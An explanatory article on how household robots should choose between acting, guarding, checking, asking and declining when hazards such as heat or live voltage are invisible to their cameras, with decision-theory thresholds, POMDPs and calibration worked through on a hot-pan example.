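# How robots should act when they cannot tell whether something is hot, live, sharp or flammable

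## What does the robot not know, and what can it do about it?

Household robots work largely from camera images, which do not show some of the facts that make an action dangerous. Suppose someone asks a robot to hand over a frying pan from a hob that is off. The camera shows the pan's shape, its position and the direction of its handle, which is all the robot needs to lift the pan and hold it out. It does not show the temperature, and the pan looks the same whether it came out of the cupboard an hour ago or someone finished frying in it a minute ago.

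An ordinary camera usually cannot show that a pan is hot. It records visible light, nearly all of which comes from lamps and windows and reflects off objects. A pan at cooking temperature also gives off infrared, but the camera does not register it. Steel starts to glow visibly only at around 500 °C, far above the temperature at which it burns a hand. Other household hazards can also be hard to see. A bare copper wire looks the same whether or not it is live. A blade seen edge-on appears as a thin line, and its cutting edge is far finer than one pixel. A clear liquid in an unmarked bottle could be water or white spirit.

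In these cases, temperature, voltage, sharpness and flammability are *hidden properties*, meaning physical facts about an object that the robot cannot determine from its current observations. Other sensors or earlier observations can help. A thermal camera would reveal that a pan is hot, and a robot that watched someone cook five minutes ago has good reason to suspect it. Hidden properties are becoming a practical problem as companies begin to sell general-purpose robots for the home. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments of humanoid robots at about 2,500 in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026.

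### From property to harm

A hazard, such as a hot pan, is different from the harm it could cause. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that judges a robot's proposed actions. Its instructions require the model to name the physical thing that could hurt someone, such as a sharp knife or an exposed wire, separately from the type of injury or damage. Whether the hazard leads to harm depends on the action and on who or what is exposed to it. A metal gripper can hold a 90 °C handle that would burn a person's skin almost at once, so the robot can carry the pan to the sink without hurting anyone but cannot safely hand it to someone.

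Whether an action is safe can also depend on the surroundings. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to turn on a switch. This is harmless in most rooms, but here the switch powers a soldering iron resting on a wooden desk. The paper writes *I* for the instruction, *K* for the agent's general knowledge and *O* for its observation of the scene, and *h* equals 1 when the information in the brackets is enough to conclude that the action is unsafe. In this example, h(I, K) = 0 and h(I, K, O) = 1, because the agent can recognize the danger only once it observes the soldering iron on the desk.

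Those two conditions do not cover the harder case of a hidden property. For the hot pan, h(I, K, O) is still 0, and only a further reading *m*, say from a thermometer, would give h(I, K, O, m) = 1. A value of 0 can therefore mean either that the action is safe or that the robot cannot tell. A robot that goes ahead whenever it finds no proof of danger treats both cases the same way. A test will not reveal this mistake if its task descriptions already contain the missing fact. For example, *HazardArena* (2026), a collection of test tasks for robot models, includes cutting a live wire and leaving a phone on a hot stove, but a robot in a real kitchen would have to find out whether the wire is live or the stove is hot.

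What the robot should do also depends on how each of the four properties changes over time. A hot pan cools roughly according to Newton's law, T(t) = T_room + (T_0 − T_room)·e^(−t/τ), where T_0 is the temperature when the heat went off and τ is a time constant that depends on the pan. With illustrative values of 180 °C at the start, a room at 20 °C and a τ of 15 minutes, the pan is at about 79 °C after 15 minutes and 42 °C after 30. Waiting can therefore make a hot pan safe, and knowing even roughly when the heat went off considerably narrows the range of possible temperatures. Waiting does not make a wire safe, because its voltage can jump from zero to mains level when someone flips a switch in another room. A reading of zero is reliable only while nobody can restore the supply. A sharp knife stays sharp, so a robot that has identified one does not need to check it again. A flammable substance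 also stays flammable, but this matters only near an ignition source, so a robot can keep an unknown bottle away from the gas ring without learning what is in it.

### What the software has to go on

In many current robots, large models trained on images and text choose the robot's actions. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the VLA Gemini Robotics 2 and the VLM Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes the VLM as a "high-level brain" that plans multi-step tasks and has a VLA carry them out. The VLM is then the *planner*, the part of the software that chooses the next step, while the VLA moves the motors.

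Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists the model's inputs as text, images, video and audio, none of which measures heat or voltage. But the model can call functions that a developer defines, so a developer could connect a thermometer and pass the reading on as text.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal picture for VLAs. The robot observes only part of the world's full state, through one or more colour images and, in some systems, *proprioception* (readings of its own joints and gripper). The model, π(a_t | o_≤t, l), gives the probability of each action *a* at time *t*, given all observations *o* so far and the instruction *l*. If a hot pan and a cold one produce the same observations, the model assigns the same probabilities to the same actions in both cases. Training can make the model more or less careful with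 both pans, but it cannot make the model treat them differently.

In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set a robot arm in front of two identical bottles, one filled with water at about 60 °C and the other at about 20 °C, and told it to pick the hot one or the cold one. They trained separate versions of the same VLA with different cameras. The robot succeeded in 32% of 50 trials with an ordinary colour camera, and in 78% with a thermal camera added. Adding a depth camera instead gave 24%, so extra information about shape did not make up for missing information about heat. These rates count whole attempts, including those that failed because the arm ran into trouble near the tabletop or a third, heated object, so the 32% does not mean that the robot chose worse than chance, and the difference between versions is more informative than any single rate.

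In a broader comparison, *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) showed four VLMs pairs of clips of people handling everyday objects and asked them to compare the two, for instance to say which bottle held more liquid. The models averaged 66.4% when the property was visible, as with a transparent bottle, and 49.8% when it was not, as with an opaque one. Chance is 50%. *TouchBench* tested properties such as fill level, softness and texture, not heat or voltage, but those present the same kind of obstacle. When the property was hidden, three of the four models picked whichever clip came second in 71% to 82% of comparisons, so an answer that looks confident can reflect only the order of the clips.

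Images can still provide some evidence about hidden properties. After training on similar clips, one of the models in TouchBench scored 67.4% from video alone on questions it had previously failed, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that it had learned indirect visual cues. In a kitchen, such cues include steam, spitting oil and a residual-heat light on the hob. They make it more likely that something is hot, but their absence proves little, since a dry iron pan at 150 °C gives off no steam.

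Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that enough information to complete a task may not be enough to complete it safely. Their example is a robot that hands someone a glass. Colour images, depth and proprioception may be enough for the robot to find, grasp and move the glass. But a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, and the robot may be able to grip and carry it equally well, even though it should not hand it to a person. They list voltage, chemical contamination, surface sharpness and friction among the states that can be hard to see.

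Tsai and colleagues find the same gap in simulation. OmniGibson, a simulator of household scenes, represents continuous temperature, heating and fire. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition that uses it, robot policies receive only colour images, depth and proprioception, and cannot access the simulator's record of each object's state. A policy could avoid handing over a hot glass if it detected steam, remembered heating the glass itself, or treated every glass as possibly hot. If somebody else heated the glass and it does not steam, only treating every glass as possibly hot would work. Tsai and colleagues want tests that repeat one handover with a cold, a warm and a dangerously hot glass, and that provide a realistic sensor for whatever vision cannot reliably reveal. Their position paper, from the University of California, Berkeley, has no experiments of its own, but its central claim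 is nearly a matter of logic, and Yu and colleagues measured an instance of it with water bottles.

### Ignorance and chance

The pan has a definite temperature, but the robot does not know it. Researchers call this kind of ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty. Whether the person who takes the pan will fumble it is a matter of chance for any robot that cannot predict a human grip, and this is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) describe the usual test for telling the two apart, which is whether more information could reduce the uncertainty. They warn that the distinction is not absolute, because a change of context can turn one kind into the other.

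A model that receives only colour images can't tell a hot pan from a cold one that looks the same. More photographs of the pan alone won't help, but a single thermometer reading will. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) puts such cases in a separate category of uncertainty, which no amount of data from the usual source will remove but one sample from another source will. The paper is about training data, but the point also applies to a robot that keeps photographing a pan. A second viewpoint may help with a blade, because its shape is easier to recognise from the side. With the pan, it helps only if it brings something new into view, such as the light on the hob.

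A robot can express its uncertainty as a probability. Its estimates have good *calibration* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the objects it calls 10% likely to be hot are hot. Calibration describes many judgements taken together and does not guarantee that any one of them is right. A perfectly calibrated robot could rate every pan that looks like ours 10% likely to be hot and still hand over a hot pan one time in ten. Small error rates also add up. Rachman and colleagues point out that a machine which acts as intended 99% of the time, and makes 10,000 movements a day, makes 100 mistakes a day. Real models have to be tested to find out how well calibrated they are, and even a reliable estimate of 10% is not enough to decide what the robot should do.

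### Five responses

The robot can *act*, picking up the pan and handing it over as though it were cold. This is right for most objects in most homes, and a robot that hesitated over every object would be of little use.

The robot can take a *guarded action*, a way of doing the task that stays safe even if the dangerous property is present. If someone asks it to hand them a pan, it might instead set the pan on a trivet within their reach and warn them that it may be hot. The robot can do this without knowing the pan's temperature, but the person doesn't get the pan handed to them as they wanted.

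Or the robot can *check* the property before the main action, using a thermal sensor for the pan or a voltage tester for the wire. It can *defer* by asking a person for information or a decision ("Have you just used this pan?") and acting on the answer. It can also *decline* by leaving the task, or the risky part of it, undone and saying why. Deferring and declining are commonly called *abstention*, because in both cases the robot holds off on the action. The best response depends on how likely the danger is, how bad the harm would be and what drawbacks the alternatives have.

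Tsai and colleagues illustrate most of this range with a desk lamp whose cord may or may not run through the handle of a glass pitcher. If the robot cannot see the cord's route, they would have it look from another viewpoint or ask the user. If the doubt remains, it should move the lamp only in a way that is safe whichever way the cord runs, or put off the move. It should treat an unresolved fact as unknown rather than as safe. They would have the robot look further only when the uncertainty could change which action is safe, so it need not check the temperature of a pan on the hob that nobody has asked for.

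*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) divides the robot's options more coarsely, into three, one of which is to ask a clarifying question. In the paper's test material, that question asks what exactly the person wants the robot to do. This is useful when the instruction is ambiguous, but "hand me the pan" is already clear, and clarifying it further would not tell the robot how hot the pan is. To defer usefully about a hidden property, the robot has to ask about the object.

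Crude versions of these responses are already on sale in NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X. 1X's *NEO* page offers an "Expert Mode" for chores the robot does not know, in which the owner schedules a session and a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. This is a form of deferring, but it has to be booked for a whole chore, so it would not help when a doubt arises halfway through one. 1X has also declined a whole category of tasks in advance by initially blocking cooking, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania. Artificial Corner's newsletter *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop* reports that NEO's safety systems will also keep it from picking up anything heavy, hot or sharp. That report is second-hand, and a rule against picking up hot objects protects people only when the robot can recognise that an object is hot, yet the hardware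 list on 1X's page names stereo cameras, microphones and motion sensors but no thermal sensor.

Tsai and colleagues note that refusing a task is not necessarily safe once the robot is moving or holding something. They ask for "safe non-completion", in which the task may fail but the protection still holds. If a robot becomes unsure whether a pan is hot after picking it up, then instead of just stopping or letting go, it has to put the pan down on a heat-tolerant surface out of reach of anyone nearby.

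## How should a robot choose between acting, guarding, checking, asking and declining?

Suppose the robot estimates a 10% chance that the pan is hot. According to decision theory, the study of rational choice, it should choose the response with the lowest *expected loss*. This is the sum, over a response's possible outcomes, of how bad each outcome is multiplied by its probability if the robot chooses that response. Philosophers usually write the rule in terms of utility, which is loss with the sign reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as EU(A) = Σ P_A(o)·U(o), where U(o) is the value of outcome o and P_A(o) is its probability given A.

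### Acting or guarding

The simplest case has two responses. Let p be the probability that the pan is hot, H the harm from handing over a hot pan, and G the cost of the guarded action, which here is the nuisance of having to pick the pan up from a trivet. The robot pays G whether or not the pan is hot, and handing over a cold pan costs nothing. The expected loss is pH for acting and G for guarding, so acting is better when pH < G, which means

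p < G/H.

The ratio G/H is the *decision threshold*, the probability of danger at which the best response changes. If a burn is 50 times as bad as the nuisance of guarding, the threshold is 2%. A robot should then guard a pan that has a 10% chance of being hot, even though the pan is nine times as likely to be cold. A robot that acted on the more likely state would choose wrongly whenever the chance of a hot pan was between 2% and 50%.

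The same pan can have several thresholds, because H depends on what the robot does with the pan and who receives it. If the guarded action still leaves some harm R when the pan is hot, the comparison becomes pH < G + pR and the threshold rises to G/(H − R). The rise is slight when R is small compared with H.

The probability and the harm also have to describe separate things. According to *The threshold model revisited*, when doctors define a disease partly by its outcomes, the classic threshold model in medicine counts those outcomes twice, once in the probability and once in the value. A robot's designers could make a similar mistake by defining p as the chance that somebody gets burned and also reducing H because many hot pans burn nobody. The calculation would then discount the danger twice. It is safer to let p be the chance that the pan is above some temperature and H the average harm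 when it is.

### Rejecting, testing and paying for information

The option of holding back has a long history in pattern recognition, the branch of computing that sorts inputs into classes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for rejecting an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and rejects anything in between. With c = 0.2, it rejects everything from 20% to 80%. The system does not need an exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. Similarly, a robot with a 2% threshold does not need to know whether a pan is 30% or 80% likely to be hot.

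*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that rejection must carry a larger penalty than a correct answer and a smaller one than an error. If the penalty for rejection is too high, the system does better by always answering. With two classes and the same penalty for either error, the limit is half that penalty, because a guess at the more likely class is wrong at most half the time. Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors.

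In the two-class version, both kinds of error are equally bad, so the region of rejection is centred on 50%. For a robot, missing a hot object is worse than a false alarm, because it causes a burn rather than the use of an unnecessary trivet. The region where the robot should hold back therefore shifts to low probabilities that the object is hot.

Medicine is a closer match, because doctors can gather information before they commit. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the *testing threshold* the doctor should withhold treatment, above the *test-treatment threshold* the doctor should treat without testing, and between them the doctor should test and follow the result. Both thresholds depend on the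 test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. For the robot, the disease corresponds to a hot pan, treatment to guarding, and withholding treatment to handing the pan over normally.

Ronald Howard of Stanford University showed how to work out what a test is worth in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal an unknown quantity, and calculated how much this would raise the decision-maker's expected profit. No real test of the quantity can be worth more than that. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own costs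 exactly would raise the expected profit to only 28/96, so the company should pay its cost accountants less than 1/96. Knowing the lowest rival bid would double the expected profit, because the company could bid just below it whenever the contract was worth having. The *value of information* depends on how much it would improve the decision, so resolving a large uncertainty can be worth very little.

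### The pan, worked through

The penalties in this example are invented. Interrupting someone with a question has a penalty of 1, handing over a hot pan 100, handing over a cold one 0, and guarding 2. The robot has a thermometer, which has a penalty of 0.5 to use. It detects 95% of hot pans and gives a false alarm for 10% of cold ones. If the robot asks the person whether the pan is hot, the person answers wrongly 2% of the time, whether the pan is hot or cold. The robot guards if the reading or answer is "hot" and acts if it is "cold".

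The expected loss of the check has three parts. The robot always pays 0.5. If the pan is hot, there is a 95% chance that it guards at a cost of 2 and a 5% chance that it hands over a hot pan at a cost of 100, which comes to 1.9 + 5 = 6.9. If the pan is cold, there is a 10% chance that it guards unnecessarily, which comes to 0.2. The total is

0.5 + 6.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.7 + 6.7p.

We can calculate the expected loss of asking in the same way, which gives 1 + 3.96p + 0.04(1 − p) = 1.04 + 3.92p. The table shows the expected loss of each response at four probabilities.

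| Response | Expected loss | p = 0.5% | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 100p | **0.50** | 5.00 | 20.00 | 40.00 |
| Check | 0.7 + 6.7p | 0.73 | **1.04** | 2.04 | 3.38 |
| Ask | 1.04 + 3.92p | 1.06 | 1.24 | **1.82** | 2.61 |
| Guard | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | **2.00** |

The robot should switch from one option to the next at the probability where their losses are equal. Acting and checking have equal losses when 100p = 0.7 + 6.7p, which gives a p of about 0.75%. Calculating the other boundaries the same way, the robot should act below about 0.75%, check up to about 12%, ask up to about 24%, and guard above that. At the 10% in the opening example, it should check with the thermometer.

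This list no longer includes the 2% threshold between acting and guarding, but that threshold still determines what the robot does after a reading. A book from the National Academies Press explains that a medical test is useful only if its result can move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In the book's example, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, a difference many physicians would find too small to justify the test. For the pan, a "cold" reading changes p to 0.05p / (0.05p + 0.9(1 − p)). If p starts above about 27%, it stays above 2% even after a "cold" reading, so the robot should guard whatever the thermometer reads. If p starts below about 0.2%, it stays below 2% even after a "hot" reading, so the robot should act either way.

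Howard's clairvoyant, who provides free and perfect knowledge, sets a limit on the loss the robot should accept to get information. With that knowledge, the robot would guard only when the pan was hot, for an expected loss of 2p. When the chance of a hot pan is 10%, this is 0.2, against 2 for the best choice without information, so perfect knowledge is worth 1.8. The thermometer's imperfect reading is worth 1.13, or 0.63 after subtracting the loss of 0.5 from taking it. The person's answer is worth 1.57, but only 0.57 after subtracting the loss of 1 from asking. When the chance is 0.5%, even perfect knowledge is worth only 0.49, so a check that adds a loss of 0.5 cannot be worthwhile, however accurate it is.

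The example also simplifies the thermometer by treating its temperature reading as a yes or no. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a graded test as binary leads doctors to test too little, because the best cutoff between a positive and a negative result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. A robot that already suspects the pan is hot should conclude that it is cold only if the reading is low. If the robot adjusts the cutoff this way, checking can be worthwhile over a wider range than 0.75% to 12%.

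### When the robot cannot guard

Now suppose there is no trivet and nowhere safe to set the pan down within the person's reach, so the robot can't guard. It can still decline, with a penalty of 5 because the person gets no pan. In the first version it would never have declined, since guarding was just as safe and had a penalty of only 2. Now it also declines instead of guarding after a "hot" result, so the penalty becomes 1 + 9.25p for checking and 1.1 + 6.8p for asking.

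| Best response | If the robot can guard (cost 2) | If it can only decline (cost 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | below 0.75% | below 1.1% |
| Check | 0.75% to 12% | 1.1% to 4.1% |
| Ask | 12% to 24% | 4.1% to 57% |
| Guard or decline | above 24% | above 57% |

Every boundary has moved, although the pan, the thermometer and the person are the same. The range for acting grows because every alternative has become worse. Asking is now better than checking in more cases because a false alarm carries a penalty of 5 instead of 2, and the thermometer gives five times as many false alarms as the person. Asking remains worthwhile up to 57% because it can avoid declining, which is much worse than using a trivet.

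If the pan is 30% likely to be hot, a robot with a trivet should therefore use it without asking, and a robot without one should ask. The two robots differ only in their available options, though the second may look more cautious. A developer must therefore list everything else the robot can do before choosing a sensible threshold for asking. A low-loss guarded action can be more useful than better information. If the pan is 40% likely to be hot, a robot with a trivet and no means of checking or asking has an expected loss of 2, while one with a thermometer and a helpful person but no trivet has an expected loss of at least 3.82.

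### Several choices in a row

These boundaries treat each response as a single choice, but the robot can take a second reading after the first. At p = 15%, asking has an expected loss of 1.63, which is better than a single check (1.71) but worse than a plan that allows a second check (1.55). If the first thermometer reading is "cold", the probability falls to about 0.97%. That is still above the 0.75% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so checking again is better than acting at once. This result holds only if the errors in the two readings are independent. A shiny steel surface can mislead an infrared thermometer in the same way twice, in which case the second reading adds no information.

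Problems of this kind are called *partially observable Markov decision processes* (POMDPs). The standard definition, which Fang and Ke (2025) give in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, has seven parts. Three are the sets of states, actions and observations. A transition rule T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and an observation rule O gives the probability of each observation. A reward function R scores each action in each state, and a discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. For the pan, the states are hot and cold, T describes how it cools, and O contains the thermometer's probabilities of 95% and 10%.

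Since the robot cannot see the state, it keeps a *belief* b, which assigns a probability to every state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

The sum predicts how the state may have changed, the factor O weights each possibility by how well it fits the observation, and the sign ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. With losses L in place of rewards, the best plan satisfies the Bellman equation:

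V(b) = min_a [ Σ_s b(s)·L(s, a) + γ · Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ].

V(b) is the lowest expected loss obtainable from belief b. The first sum is the loss from the next action alone, and the second is the loss from everything that follows, averaged over what the robot might observe. A check usually compares poorly on the first sum, because it adds some loss and achieves nothing by itself, but it can still be the best action if it lowers the second sum enough. The equation therefore includes Howard's value of information without needing a separate term.

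For a single pan, the belief is one number and a computer can solve the problem easily. A kitchen with 20 objects, each of which may or may not be dangerous, has 2^20 states, or about a million, and the belief needs a probability for each. The number of plans grows even faster, because a full plan specifies an action after every possible series of observations. With five actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 78,125 three-step plans and about 4.7 × 10^21 five-step plans. Solvers can discard most of these without examining them individually, but the number grows so fast that people rarely attempt exact solutions for realistic problems. A household robot also seldom knows T and O well enough for an exact solution to be much use.

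Robots therefore rely on approximations, such as the pan thresholds, which are based on looking only one response ahead. Another is a large language model, which Fang and Ke argue can behave roughly like a POMDP solver when it reasons about what it has observed. Their method, InfoSeeker, prompts the model to gather information before it plans. They tested it in text simulations with models that are now well out of date. In a block-stacking task where the agent did not know what it was holding at the start, Gemini Flash 2.0 succeeded in 62% of attempts with InfoSeeker and at most 22% with earlier methods. In a harder version with several stacks, GPT-4o succeeded in 26% with InfoSeeker and 50% with the best of the other methods, so deliberately gathering information does not always help. Their reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so if it were used unchanged in a kitchen, a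 robot that burned someone while completing the task would still receive the full reward.

*When to Make a Decision* (Barros, Kerzel and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Hamburg, proposes a design that combines most of the five responses: the robot repeatedly chooses between exploring, inspecting an object, asking the user and carrying out the task. It might lift boxes to find out which are empty. The team plans to compare ways of gathering information by cost, risk and expected reduction in uncertainty, but has not yet built the system or reported results. The robot would carry out the task once its confidence passed a defined threshold. For hidden hazards, that threshold would have to depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Being 98% sure that a pan is cold is just enough to skip guarding if a burn is 50 times as bad as guarding, but far from enough if it is 1,000 times as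 bad.

### Who sets the harm figure?

The figure of 100 for a burn determines most of these results, but it isn't based on any measurement, and people would disagree about it. In a 1980 paper in the same collection, Howard describes a way for people to price small risks to their own lives. When he tried it in class exercises, some participants' answers implied that their lives were worth $1 million, and others' implied $50 million. If people disagree as widely about burns, their thresholds for guarding will also differ by a factor of 50, for example 2% for one person and 0.04% for another. *The threshold model revisited* similarly criticizes the original medical model for not explicitly taking the decision-maker's values into account.

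A robot's behaviour implies a figure for how bad a burn is, even if its makers never state one. If guarding counts as a loss of 2 and the robot instead hands over a pan that is 1% likely to be hot, it is treating a burn as a loss of at most 200. These implied figures can also conflict. In a 1978 paper on nuclear safety, included in Howard and Matheson's collection, Owen, Matheson and Howard found that different design decisions implied very inconsistent values of life. They argued that using a single explicit value would reduce the expected number of deaths for the same spending. The same argument applies to a robot whose makers tune its caution with pans and knives separately. If it accepts a long delay to prevent a burn but only a short one to prevent an equally bad cut, shifting some of the delay from pans to knives would prevent more injuries for the same total delay.

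Howard himself proposed that designers of cars and hammers, who already balance safety against cost, print on each product the value of life they had used, so that buyers could compare. This would at least expose a robot maker that had set the value very low. It is less clear that buyers could use the figure. When Howard presented the method at a symposium, one listener said he had not understood a word of it. And visitors to the home would not see the label.

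### Can injury be traded against delay?

Some people will object to this calculation because they believe no saving of time can justify a burn, though few follow that rule in their own cooking. Taken literally, the rule makes H infinite and G/H zero, so the robot would have to guard whenever p was above zero. Since the robot can never be completely certain that a pan is cool, it would have to guard when handling every pan, including one straight from the cupboard.

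A more plausible objection is that small risks may have a price but grave ones do not. Howard's method allows for this. He imagines offering someone money to swallow a pill that kills with probability p. Under the preferences Howard assumes for him, a 25-year-old man who spends $20,000 a year would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk for $243. The price rises in proportion to the risk up to about 1 in 100, then faster. Above 10.3% no sum is enough, so the man would refuse to sell his life or play Russian roulette.

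This also limits how the robot can use a fixed H. Multiplying 100 by p is reasonable while p is small, but may understate how strongly people object to a 30% chance of a burn. The simplification matters little in the pan example, because the robot never hands over a pan it considers more than about 0.8% likely to be hot. At higher probabilities, it guards or first gets a reading or answer that lowers the probability.

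A person may have no settled view about how much waiting a small burn is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think rationality does not require one. Most decision theorists require only that someone could fill the gaps in their preferences without contradiction. A robot can handle such gaps by using a range of values. If H could reasonably be anything from 50 to 1,000 and guarding counts as 2 on the same scale, every value in the range favours acting when the probability of harm is below 0.2% and guarding when it is above 4%. Between those limits, the choice depends on a view that the person may not have, so the robot can guard by default or ask which the person prefers.

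### Should the person at risk decide?

Howard held that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without consent, and that only the person at risk, or an agent that person has chosen, may use Howard's method to accept one. An owner who chooses a robot's settings could be said to appoint it as an agent for risks to the owner, but that choice does not count as consent from a guest or a child who takes the pan.

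Someone has to decide for people who have not been consulted. A. S. Curran, a county health commissioner, told Howard after his talk that her job regularly required her to do this. Howard disliked the idea, but robot makers will be in the same position with every owner who never opens the settings menu. Asking for consent at each handover does not solve the problem, because in the pan example a question adds a loss of 1 before anyone answers it, which is more than the expected loss of acting when p is below 1%.

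A fixed cap on risk is a workable compromise, and Howard proposed one for the law. He multiplied the probability of death by the value that the person at risk places on their own life. If the result was below about a hundred-thousandth of average annual income, the law would ignore the risk. Above about a thousandth, the person could have the activity stopped unless they had agreed to it. Between those limits, the activity could go ahead if those responsible bought enough insurance to pay for a death. Howard put the upper limit at $10, which would protect the man in his example from any imposed risk of death above about 4 in a million.

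For a robot, the cap could be a limit on the chance of handing someone a hot pan, and the robot would choose the response with the lowest expected loss among those that stay within it. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, another invented figure. The robot may then act only when p is at most 0.1%. A single check misses 5% of hot pans, so it is acceptable only when p is at most 2%. A question has a 2% error rate, so it is acceptable only up to 5%. Above 5%, the robot has to guard. The limit protects people whose preferences the robot does not know, and the robot cannot exceed it to avoid delay, although someone still has to choose the limit. It can also increase the household's expected loss. When p is 10%, the robot must guard, with an expected loss of 2, although checking would have had an expected loss of 1.37, a difference of 0.63.

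## How far can the robot's own estimate of danger be trusted?

Every threshold in the pan example assumes that the robot's probability is right. Suppose the robot estimates a 0.5% chance that a pan is hot, but 5% of the pans it rates this way turn out to be hot. The robot hands the pan over without checking, because checking only becomes worthwhile at 0.75%. Its expected loss is 5, and a check would have cut this to about 1.04. A large error at higher probabilities can be harmless, since the robot guards the pan whether it estimates a 40% or an 80% chance that it is hot. The low estimates need to be the most accurate, because the robot acts on them without checking.

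### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, someone has to collect many estimates and find out what was true in each case. Imagine that a robot estimates how likely each of 1,000 pans is to be hot, and a person then measures them all, with these invented results:

| Robot's estimate | Pans | Hot pans | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 4.5 points |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 10% | 0 |
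| 60% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed rate in each group against the robot's estimate. With perfect calibration, every point would lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.5% lies above the diagonal because the robot underestimates the danger, and the point for 60% lies below it because the robot overestimates the danger.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group. For the 1,000 pans it is 0.8 × 0.045 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.046. Real estimates rarely fall into three neat groups, so researchers sort them into bins, and the result depends on the bins they choose. If all 1,000 pans went into one bin, the average estimate would be 4.9% and the overall rate 7.5%, so the ECE would drop to 0.026. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*,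 that the choice of bins can change which method looks best. Ten bins of equal width would put every estimate below 10% into the same bin, so the ECE would not show whether the robot was right about which pans fall below 0.75%.

The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the estimate and y is 1 if the pan was hot and 0 if it was cold. A hot pan that the robot rated at 0.5% adds 0.99 to the sum, and a cold pan rated at 10% adds 0.01. The average for the 1,000 pans is 0.0671, and lower is better. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by reporting the true probabilities.

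If the robot replaced its three estimates with the observed rates, its Brier score would fall by 0.0036, to 0.0635. The 50 pans rated at 60% would account for 0.0020 of that improvement, and the 800 pans rated at 0.5% for 0.0016. But the robot would guard a pan at either 60% or the observed 40%, so correcting that estimate wouldn't change what it does. Correcting the 0.5% estimate would make it check 800 pans that it would otherwise have handed over, which would reduce its total expected loss by about 3,170. A general-purpose score can therefore reflect little of what matters to a robot with a low threshold.

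### Good order, wrong probabilities

A model can also be good or bad at *ranking*, which means giving hot pans higher estimates than cold ones. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hot pan has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen cold one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC for the pans in the table is 0.66. Changing every 0.5% estimate to 5% would not affect the pans' order or the AUROC, but the robot would treat 800 pans differently.

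Conversely, a constant estimate can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one case from another, as Lin and colleagues point out. A model that rated every pan at 7.5% would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. It would still be quite useful for the pan decision, because the robot would check every pan, for a total expected loss of about 1,200. The estimates in the table rank the pans better but lead to a total of about 4,300. Correcting them to match the observed rates reduces the total to about 1,130.

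This is encouraging for hidden properties. A model can't tell which of two identical-looking pans is more likely to be hot, but it can learn how often pans that look like that are hot. In this example, most of the benefit comes from getting that rate right.

### Getting a probability out of a model

Language models and many VLAs produce their output in small units called *tokens*, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. A developer can show a VLM the pan, ask whether it is hot, and read off the probability of "yes". This takes only one run of the model, but some commercial services withhold the probabilities. The probability is also for one particular word, and Lin and colleagues note that a model can look less certain than it is if it divides its probability among several phrasings of the same answer. In these VLAs, the tokens represent movements, so a high probability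 means that the model strongly favours one way of moving the gripper. This is little evidence of the pan's temperature, since a hot pan and a cold one need the same grip.

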